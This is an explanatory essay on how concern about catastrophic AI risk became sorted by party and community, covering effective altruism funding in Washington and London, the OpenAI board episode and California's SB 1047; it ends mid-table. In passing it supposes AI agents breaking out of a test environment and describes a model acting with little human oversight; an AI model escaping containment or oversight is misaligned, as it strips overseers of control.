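# How concern about catastrophic AI risk became tied to parties and communities, and whether that makes later agreement harder

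## What political sorting is, and the groups and labels in the AI debate

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass casualties, comparable damage, or a loss of human control over AI systems. Before 2023, very few politicians had a position on it. Over the next three years, many American legislators and officials took one, and it became easier to predict a person's position from the people they associated with and, less reliably, from their party. Political scientists call this "sorting."

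Leading Republicans have spoken about AI risk in different ways. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). In November 2026 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped both parties would end up "finding common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Republicans may have changed their minds in between, or the two men may have held the same view of the danger, since Vance was talking about the agenda of a conference and Cruz about the work of the next Congress. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires some vocabulary.

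### Sorting and polarization

Sorting occurs when people's positions on an issue come to line up with their party or community, whether or not those positions grow more extreme. Polarization occurs when positions move towards opposite extremes. Abrams and Fiorina (2015) describe polarization as the extremes growing at the expense of the middle.

Imagine a legislature of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, and a bill that would require AI developers to test their most capable models before release. Half the members favour the bill and half oppose it, and those totals stay the same throughout this example.

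| | Democrats for / against | Republicans for / against | Whole chamber | Correct guesses from party alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 | 50 / 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Partial sorting | 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 | 50 / 50 | 80 of 100 |
| Complete sorting | 50 / 0 | 0 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 100 of 100 |

Between the top row and the bottom row, 25 Democrats switched to supporting the bill and 25 Republicans switched to opposing it. Nobody needed to adopt an extreme view. The bill is one vote short of a majority in every row, but sorting makes that vote harder for its sponsors to get. With no sorting, it could come from a member of either party, who would join 25 party colleagues already in favour. With complete sorting, it has to come from a Republican willing to break with the other 49.

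The chamber could polarize without sorting. Suppose the bill's opponents went from wanting a lighter version to wanting no AI law at all, and its supporters went from wanting tests to wanting a halt to development, while each party still split 25 to 25.

Morris Fiorina, a political scientist at Stanford, works through similar head-counts for voters. In *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, he argues that the American public has sorted since the 1970s with little or no polarization, while Congress has both sorted and polarized. Government Executive's *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?* (2013), a comment on his work, argues from the survey data that voters polarized as they sorted, and that the two are parts of the same phenomenon. Even if that is true of American voters, Fiorina is still right that either process can logically occur without the other. This matters for a young issue like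 AI, because a legislative chamber could sort on it before most of its members hold any strong view.

Fiorina also reports that members of Congress rarely convert. Congress sorted mainly because Republicans took the seats of conservative southern Democrats, and Democrats took those of liberal north-eastern Republicans. AI has not been a political issue long enough for much of this replacement to happen. Many legislators who sort on AI are presumably taking a position on it for the first time.

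Everything so far concerns party sorting, in which Republicans and Democrats come to hold different positions. Community sorting works the same way, except that positions line up with a social or intellectual group, such as venture investors, instead of a party. A legislature can have a lot of party sorting and almost no community sorting, or the reverse.

### How an issue sorts

An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure that shows followers which position their side holds. Few legislators can judge for themselves how likely an AI system is to escape its developer's control, and copying someone who shares their other views is an easy way to choose a position. Fiorina uses abortion as an example. Delegates to the parties' presidential conventions had begun to diverge before the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, but ordinary Democrats and Republicans took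 nearly two decades to follow them. The public as a whole hardly moved, and people continued, on average, to support legal abortion in about four of the six circumstances listed in a long-running survey. Cue-taking would explain why leaders diverged first, but activists and voters may instead have reacted to the same things at different speeds. Experiments that vary the cue give a better test. In Fiorina's account, legislators are themselves the elite, so they must take their own cues from others, such as a president, a committee chairman, a donor or an adviser they trust.

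Identity-protective reasoning means judging evidence by whether accepting it would put a person at odds with their own group. Here the legislator does look at the evidence. She reads that a company's AI agents broke out of a test environment, remembers that her colleagues mock the people who predicted this, and decides that the report is weak. Research on party loyalty suggests why the pressure to side with the group might be strong. Mason (2015), in *I Disrespectfully Agree*, compares a partisan to a sports fan rather than a banker choosing an investment, and cites an experiment in which party labels biased people's judgements of two candidates with identical positions. Her own analysis of American election surveys from 1972 to 2004 supports the view that people whose party and ideology line up show more bias and anger towards the other side, even when their positions on issues are moderate.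 Mason measured bias, activism and anger among voters, not how anyone weighs technical evidence, so it is an inference that party loyalty would lead a legislator to misread an incident report.

Distinguishing cue-following from identity-protective reasoning helps predict when legislators will change position. A legislator who follows cues should move soon after the leader does, but one who is protecting an identity should be more stubborn, because such a person discounts new evidence.

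### Belief, policy and company

Legislators can sort on whether they believe in the risk, which policies they support, and whom they are willing to be seen with. They can easily sort on one of these without sorting on the others, though much commentary treats all three as the same thing.

People's beliefs about AI risk don't determine which policies they support. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants to race China and also to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, the way nuclear weapons and airplanes are regulated (Gioino 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, wants a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI smarter than humans. The people most worried about catastrophe also disagree among themselves. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks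 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes a dispute over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing their models or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead.

Support for a policy also doesn't show what someone believes about AI risk. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) lists measures that should appeal both to people who fear AI could cause human extinction and to people who regard that fear as hype: independent audits, public tracking of incidents, and clear rules on who pays for harm. A senator who votes for audits may be worried about rogue AI or about biased hiring software.

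People also differ in whom they are willing to be associated with. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (Thorburn et al., 2023) quotes a complaint that anyone who raised the danger of uncontrollable AI risked being "mocked and treated like a crazy person" and harming their job prospects. A legislator might accept the risk and support the bill, but still refuse to appear publicly with the organization that drafted it.

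### The communities

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical and charitable movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. Its donors fund much of the work on catastrophic AI risk, though many effective altruists give to global health instead. Rationalists are an overlapping, largely online community interested in how to reason well under uncertainty. Thorburn and colleagues find that members of the two communities make up a large share of the people working on the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of specifying complicated human aims precisely enough for a machine to pursue them. These people generally think that if AI keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control. They share several worries with their critics, including competitive pressure and unaccountable technology companies, although they are caricatured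 as caring only about extinction.

AI ethics researchers work in a different academic tradition, which grew out of research on algorithmic bias and fairness, critical theory, and the social study of science and technology. They study harms that are already occurring, such as discrimination, surveillance and poor working conditions for the people who label data. According to Thorburn and colleagues, most of them consider uncontrollable AI a negligible prospect for the foreseeable future. If the danger is negligible, spending money and attention on it takes them away from people whom AI is hurting now, and talk of all-powerful machines serves mainly to advertise the companies that build them. If the danger is real, the ethics researchers are dismissing it without having answered the arguments. Each side also complains that the other is rude. Some on the ethics side coined the acronym TESCREAL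 to criticize seven movements together, including transhumanism, rationalism and EA, and the people it targets complain that it conflates distinct ideas.

Accelerationists hold that AI should develop as fast as possible with few legal limits. Many venture investors also oppose AI regulation, often because compliance costs fall hard on start-ups. Their policy ideal is "permissionless innovation", in which developers release products without first asking a regulator and the law deals with harms as they appear. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the Paris speech in those terms and contrasted it with European-style precaution. The argument has some merit, because delay can also hurt people who would have benefited from a new medicine or a cheaper service, and those people are easy to overlook. Some advocates treat the opposing concerns as enemies.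 Arnold and Toner cite a venture capitalist's manifesto, popular in Silicon Valley, that lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy", which puts alignment researchers and ethics researchers on the same side.

National-security hawks judge AI by its effect on the balance of power, above all with China. President Trump often uses their argument. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) includes a recording of him telling technology executives in September 2026, "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser." He concludes that regulation could slow America down, but a hawk need not agree. Someone who fears hostile weapons has good reason to want to know whether an American model would help a stranger build one, and to keep advanced chips away from rivals.

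Populists present politics as a contest between ordinary people and a powerful few, and in the AI debate the few are technology companies. Sanders told McQue that people fear for their jobs, their privacy, their children's mental health and their democracy. On the right, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has introduced a bill to make AI developers liable for harm, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Such politicians seem to become concerned about catastrophic risk more because they distrust the companies than because of any theory of alignment. They belong to both parties, which makes it hard to divide the issue along party lines.

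None of these groups mapped neatly onto a party at the start. In 2023 Thorburn and colleagues pointed to people on both the left and the right who took uncontrollable AI seriously, and to others on both sides who did not. By August 2024 Arnold and Toner saw the ethics researchers' concerns as echoing those of the left, while many people worried about catastrophe were closer to techno-libertarians or security hawks. Republican leaders in Congress were by then embracing laissez-faire. On that description, worry about catastrophe was a weak indicator of a person's party.

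### "Doomer", "e/acc" and other names

In the 2000s, people on internet forums about dwindling oil supplies used "doomer" for those who expected industrial society to collapse. In the AI debate, it means someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and it is usually used by opponents. Some of the people it describes call themselves doomers as a joke, but most prefer to say that they work on "AI safety". Ethics researchers object that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that discrimination is not a safety matter for the people it harms.

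"E/acc", short for effective accelerationism, is a name its adherents chose. Pseudonymous posters on Twitter coined it in 2022 as a play on "effective altruism", and supporters added it to their user names. The best known of them, "Beff Jezos", turned out in 2023 to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and start-up founder. Many investors who dislike AI regulation never adopted the label, and their critics are often the ones who call them "accelerationists".

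Of these two names, "doomer" is mostly an insult, while the other began as a label people chose for themselves. A count of the "doomers" in Washington would depend on how hostile the person counting was, as well as on what people believed.

Even words that sound technical can mislead. Trump has declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", MeriTalk reports, while Sanders wants superintelligence banned. The two men disagree on policy, but they also mean different things by the word. The Trump administration uses "SI" as its name for AI in general, while Sanders means systems smarter than humans.

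### What counts as evidence of sorting

Roll calls, the recorded votes of individual legislators, are the strongest evidence because they commit members in public. They are also scarce, since most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and leaders have little reason to call a vote on a bill that will fall short. The bills that do get a vote tend to cover several subjects. On 9 November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that includes protections for electricity customers near data centers, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The vote was cross-party and touched on AI, but we can't infer from it what those 98 senators think of catastrophic risk.

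Sponsorship fills some of the gap, since any member can sponsor a bill that never reaches the floor. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* names two bipartisan proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. But a bill needs only one sponsor from each party to count as bipartisan, even if every other Democrat supports it and every other Republican opposes it. Sponsors may also expect their bill to fail, in which case they risk little by signing it.

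Public statements are plentiful and easy to date, so they are good for identifying when a politician changes position. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Cruz called the technology "scary stuff" on a daytime television programme. But politicians speak to an audience, and a statement may reflect the audience's fears, the speaker's own, or a wish to be associated with certain people. Some speakers also change position often, which makes their views hard to record. Sanders says Trump "changes his mind every day" and counts this as grounds for hope.

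Anonymous surveys of officials come closest to measuring private belief, because the respondent has no audience to please. But few officials reply, those who do may be unusually interested in the subject, and an assistant may have filled in the form. Anonymity also prevents researchers from checking answers against votes.

Polls of voters are easier to find than evidence about officials, but they are a poor substitute. In an NBC News exit poll from the 2026 congressional elections, cited by MeriTalk, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The gap is large, but because the question combined AI with data centers, some answers may reflect concern about electricity bills rather than AI itself. The poll also measured how much people cared, not which policies they wanted. Fiorina argues in Stanford News' *Party sorting to blame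 for political stalemate, says Stanford political scientist* that sorting is much further along among politicians and activists than among the public. A mild party gap among voters is therefore compatible with a wide one in Congress.

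## How the "effective altruism" label reached Washington and London in 2023

In early October 2023, anyone in Washington who had heard of effective altruism had probably heard of it through Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was then on trial for fraud. On 13 October, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen people working on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

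### The Horizon fellows

Few congressional offices employ anyone with technical expertise, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits provide it by paying fellows to work in those offices or in federal agencies. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

Politico found Horizon fellows in the offices of the three senators on whom Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, relied most for AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

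The phrase "took over" overstates the role of some of these fellows. Young's office said its fellow specialized in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. A Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. But the fellows in Rounds's and Heinrich's offices attended a closed Senate forum on AI that September, and an Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" as something fellows would do.

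Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and the fellows might write the rules for both companies. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected more to routing the money through Horizon, which he thought masked its source.

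Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that his organization had played no active role in selecting, training or placing fellows. These replies are only partly convincing, because a programme that advertises for people with a certain interest will attract them even if it does not screen applicants. In its August 2022 description of the fellowship, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", although it also welcomed ideological diversity.

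Horizon disclosed many of the placements on its public website, where Politico found them. The money was harder to trace, because Levine would not give a total beyond the first $3 million and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy.

### RAND and Biden's executive order

Open Philanthropy gave much larger sums to research organizations. The table lists the main grants that Politico and Open Philanthropy's own grant pages describe.

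| Recipient | Grants |
|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million before its launch in 2019, $42 million in 2021 |
| OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory | $30 million in 2017 |
| RAND, a policy research organization founded after the Second World War | $5.5 million in April 2023, $10 million in May, $10.5 million in October |
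| Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group | $5.2 million in late 2022 |
| Horizon | nearly $3 million in 2022 |

RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET and then worked on technology policy in Biden's White House. In September 2023 he joined the trust that oversees Anthropic. Politico described the April gift as money to research risks from advanced AI, but Open Philanthropy records that Matheny put it into a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* shows that he could also spend the October gift as he chose. The three gifts total $26 million, roughly 7% of one year's income at RAND, which took in over $350 million a year according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*. RAND did not depend on Open Philanthropy in the way CSET did, but a chief executive can start new work more easily with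 discretionary money than with money tied to a contract.

Some RAND staff were already pressing for new rules. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there, emailed members of a network of policy groups a plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said that Alstott wanted it private because it was unfinished, and that no funder could influence RAND's recommendations.

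President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. Section 4 required companies building the most powerful general-purpose models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. In December Politico reported that Alstott and his colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, relied on that report in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released. Cruz noted that days before the signing Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting, while a RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

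Cruz also claimed that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. But Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing, when the drafting was presumably well under way, so his testimony and the order may both have come out of the same discussions.

This evidence suggests that RAND had a role in Section 4 of the order, but its influence over the whole order is much more doubtful. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* set out eight principles, which included civil rights, privacy and support for workers as well as safety. It did not create the licensing system that Alstott had proposed. In January 2025 Donald Trump told officials to terminate Biden's measures on advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

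### The advisers around Rishi Sunak

Politico also claimed that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "now largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had announced £100 million for an expert taskforce, according to a ministerial statement to Parliament. The taskforce was helping to prepare the AI safety summit that Sunak would host at Bletchley Park in November.

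*Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by The Citizens, a nonprofit group of journalists, went through the taskforce's members one by one. It objected that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the advisory board, had worked at OpenAI and had advised Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million. Christiano was also sharing a house at the time with Open Philanthropy's executive director. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher helping the taskforce plan its work, had received five grants totaling $2.34 million from funders linked to effective altruism. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) repeated the findings and wrote that Krueger had "personally received" about that much. The phrase suggests private income, though academics who run laboratories normally spend such grants on research.

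The official membership list is more mixed. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven people to its advisory board. Three were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A fourth was a family doctor who led the body representing Britain's medical colleges. The Citizens tied only one of the other three, Christiano, to effective altruism. It objected to Yoshua Bengio and Matt Clifford over links to Google and other technology firms.

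Effective altruists had a larger role in the technical work. The taskforce announced partnerships with six outside groups, and at least three of these (Christiano's Alignment Research Center, RAND and the Center for AI Safety) had taken money from Open Philanthropy or similar funders. So many alignment researchers were effective altruists or rationalists that a government wanting to test for loss of control would have struggled to staff the work without them, which could explain these ties without a conspiracy. Most of the critics cared more about whether the government should have given the subject such priority.

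Sunak had also heard about AI directly from the companies. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a meeting in Downing Street in May 2023 with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, acknowledged the complaints about the summit's narrow guest list and "doom-laden" agenda, but still thought the prime minister deserved credit for trying to lead.

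### What the critics wanted

AI ethics researchers used the label to explain why they thought politicians were focusing on the wrong problem. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from biased, error-prone and invasive systems already in use. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried that Congress would legislate on technology once and then lose interest. If he was right, attention to distant risks would displace attention to present ones. RAND's spokesman answered that analysts could study both.

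Not all of the ethics researchers who objected doubted the risk. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks deserve attention, but objects that effective altruism receives "outsized resources" because it suits Silicon Valley. That position is compatible with wanting frontier models tested.

Investors had a different grievance. Marc Andreessen's June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* borrowed an old account of how alcohol prohibition won support from both Baptists and bootleggers. In the venture capitalist's version, sincere believers in AI catastrophe make the moral case for regulation, and executives of large AI companies profit when the rules keep out start-ups and open-source rivals. Raji made nearly the same economic argument about licensing, which she said "concentrates existing monopolies". But she wanted stricter rules on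 harms that companies were already causing, whereas Andreessen wanted companies left free to build.

Levine replied to both that rules aimed at frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller firms, which build less dangerous systems. This is right about a start-up that stays small, but less persuasive about one that hopes to catch up with the leaders, since it would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor. The supposed beneficiaries also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to license developers, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publicly that he opposed the idea because it looked like "picking winners".

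In Congress, the first organized challenge came from both parties. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that Biden had told to develop standards for AI safety. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office, lists three Democrats and three Republicans as signatories. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) treated the letter as a warning about groups like RAND. Two months later, Data & Society, whose researchers study AI's present harms, cited the letter in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), which argued that claims about AI safety methods lacked scientific validity.

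The committee that sent this letter had a Horizon fellow on its staff in October. It had also invited Matheny to testify in June (House Science Committee, 2023), but neither connection seems to have made its leaders deferential.

The critics did not share a party in 2023. Skaggs was a Democrat, Venkatasubramanian had helped write a Democratic administration's AI policy, and Andreessen did not endorse Trump until July 2024. The politicians who took the risk seriously also came from different parties. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". In Britain, the government under attack was Conservative, and Byline Times criticized it from the left, fearing that its advisers would bring about a "neoliberal digital future".

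News outlets quickly fitted Politico's story to their own audiences. TYT (2023), a progressive video network, presented it on the day it was published as a story about billionaires shaping policy. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation also objected to billionaires, but called Open Philanthropy's backing "left-wing".

Cruz's letter of September 2024 went much further in tying the issue to party. He described the safety standards as "woke", accused RAND of having helped the Biden administration to censor Americans online, and linked the whole effort to Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. He also said that the order protected established AI companies, an argument shared by Andreessen and Raji that was not at first tied to a party. His footnotes cite Fox News and Breitbart, but also *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, an essay from Tech Policy Press, a site where many ethics researchers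 publish.

### Bankman-Fried and the OpenAI board

Two events in November 2023 made the label more damaging. The first came on 2 November, when a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy over the collapse of FTX, which had left more than a million customers facing losses. He had been the world's best-known effective altruist and one of the largest donors to Democratic campaigns in 2022, though he said he had also given secretly to Republicans.

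The damage to effective altruism's reputation began before Bankman-Fried's conviction. Politico was already calling him "disgraced", and Byline Times had noted that Ought, a research nonprofit with Christiano on its board, received $5 million from an FTX fund. Byline also reported that leading effective altruists had been warned about him years earlier and kept taking his money. Officials who relied on these leaders' advice had reason to care how well they judged their funders, though this has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous. After the conviction, calling someone an effective altruist also reminded listeners of Bankman-Fried's fraud.

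On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and both lost their seats. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and later co-wrote the Lawfare article on "doomers" and "ethicists" discussed above, so she is both a participant in this dispute and an observer of it. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, publicly blamed the board members' "religion" of effective altruism.

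The evidence for Khosla's reading is weak. The board did not cite safety as its reason, and a law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not a dispute over product safety or the pace of development. But investors had watched a few directors come close to destroying a company worth tens of billions of dollars. Many of them blamed effective altruism, and in Silicon Valley the label came to suggest someone who could not be trusted with a business.

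Critics in Washington said that effective altruists served the interests of OpenAI and Anthropic, but in California the charge was that they had tried to wreck OpenAI. A loose movement can include people of both kinds, but it is hard to describe it as one network with one commercial aim. Cruz offered McCauley's seat on OpenAI's board as evidence of RAND's closeness to the company, without mentioning that she had lost the seat after voting to dismiss its chief executive.

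### How much influence the money bought

The grants clearly bought access by putting people in rooms where legislators discussed AI and paying for expertise that congressional offices lacked. They probably also helped set the agenda, since a senator whose only technical adviser has studied catastrophic risk will hear more about it than one whose adviser has studied hiring software.

It is much harder to show that the money changed anyone's position. Nobody has compared what the same offices would have done with other fellows, or with none, and offices already interested in AI risk may have been the most eager to take a Horizon fellow. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, an otherwise unfriendly account, concedes that officials' ties to CSET do not prove that the think tank or its donors dictated their opinions. People sometimes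 disagree with their benefactors. Neil Lawrence, whose Cambridge professorship is named after DeepMind, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023) that there was "a very serious danger of regulatory capture" by large technology companies.

The claim that the funders wanted profit is even weaker. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board. But Moskovitz promised to put any returns into his charitable work. If he keeps that promise, he gains nothing personally, though a smaller conflict of interest remains because his philanthropy would have more to spend if Anthropic prospered. Some effective altruists saw a related problem. In a forum discussion, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one commenter accused Politico of bad faith but also worried that the movement's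 funders avoided paying for campaigns to pause AI because they did not want to lose influence with AI companies.

Open Philanthropy's methods were not unusual. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022) describes how the charity of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google with heavy investments in AI, indirectly paid the salary of an official who became chief of staff of Biden's science office. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has placed scientists in Congress for decades, ran a group of AI fellows in 2023 with money from companies that included Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. These companies had a more direct financial stake in AI policy than Open Philanthropy. Meta alone reported spending about $19 million on federal lobbying that year, across all subjects, more than six times Horizon's initial grant.

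Spending on lobbyists and spending on fellows are not strictly comparable, because fellows work inside the offices that lobbyists try to influence. That is a good reason to want to know who pays for fellows. Skaggs asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from, a rule that would have applied equally to Schmidt's charity, the technology companies and Open Philanthropy.

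## California's SB 1047 in 2024: a fight between communities inside one party

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. It would have made California the first American state to require developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophes. Democrats held more than three-quarters of the seats in each chamber of the legislature, and the governor, Gavin Newsom, was also a Democrat. Republicans had too few seats to stop the bill, so the argument that mattered was among Democrats and the companies, investors and researchers trying to persuade them.

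### What the bill required

As introduced, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations or likely to perform about as well as one that was. No developer had yet announced a model that large. Before training a covered model, a developer could make a "positive safety determination". This meant a reasonable belief that the model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, even after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications, according to *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a summary of an early version by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

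Developers who could not make that determination would have to take a list of precautions and certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they had done so. They would send the certificates to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) lists the regulator and a public computing cluster among the bill's main provisions.

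Legislators amended the bill ten times. In June they added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a threshold based only on the number of computing operations would eventually have applied to small companies.

The most important changes came in August, when the bill was before the Assembly's appropriations committee. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe, a standard courts have long applied, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they had prevented it. The attorney general could no longer seek a fine for a breach of the safety rules unless the breach had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. A start-up that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning (further training) someone else's model would not count as that model's developer.

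The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines the "critical harms" that developers had to guard against:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
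- other harms of comparable severity.

The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down promptly. The developer had to publish the plan, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Companies renting out very large amounts of computing power had to identify customers who bought enough to train a covered model.

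The maximum fine for a harmful or imminently dangerous violation depended on the cost of the computing power used for training. A developer that had spent $200 million on it could have paid up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages and could ask a court to order a developer to comply before anyone came to harm. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat reserved for the open-source community, would approve updates to the computing threshold.

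The shutdown rule applied only to models that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to switch off copies of Llama that other people had downloaded. But the duty of care also covered modified copies, so a developer that released its model openly could have been liable for failing to guard against what someone else did with it. Many open-source advocates still opposed the bill for this reason after the August amendments, which had not addressed their objection.

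### The floor votes

News reports disagree about the Assembly's vote count, so the totals below come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which reproduces the legislature's action history. The last column shows how many seats each party held on the day of the vote.

| Vote in 2024 | For | Against | Not voting | Democrats / Republicans |
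|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 21 May | 32 | 1 | 7 | 32 / 8 |
| Assembly, 28 August | 48 | 16 | 15 | 62 / 17 |
| Senate, on the Assembly's amendments, 29 August | 30 | 9 | 1 | 31 / 9 |

In the Assembly, 46 Democrats and two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted for the bill. Of the remaining 16 Democrats and 15 Republicans, 16 voted no and 15 did not vote, so at least one Democrat voted no. Two of the 16 Democrats were on sick leave, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). The other 14 were at work that day but did not vote for the bill. Bills in California need a majority of all the seats in a chamber, which is 41 in the Assembly, so not voting hurt the bill as much as voting no.

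For comparison, the same journal records a party-line vote that afternoon, when the Assembly passed SB 1337, a bill on election law, by 55 to 17. All 17 Republicans voted against it and no Democrat did. The journal also records members changing their votes on several bills after the roll call, which may be why early reports of the SB 1047 count differ from the final one.

Senate Republicans seem to have turned against the bill between May and August. In committee on 16 May, all five Democrats voted for it and both Republicans abstained, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). Five days later, only one senator voted no. By the end of August, nine voted no, the same as the number of Republicans in the Senate after a Democrat changed parties that month. A party-line vote is the most likely explanation, though the totals would also fit one or two Democrats opposing the bill and one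 or two Republicans supporting it. The bill had become weaker since May, so perhaps the senators were reacting more to a summer of industry complaints than to the text.

This was party sorting, but it did not affect the outcome. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists four sponsors in the legislature, all Democrats, and Democratic votes alone would have been enough to pass the bill.

### Who was for it and who was against it

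| Group | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic politicians | Scott Wiener; 46 Assembly members | Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, all members of Congress |
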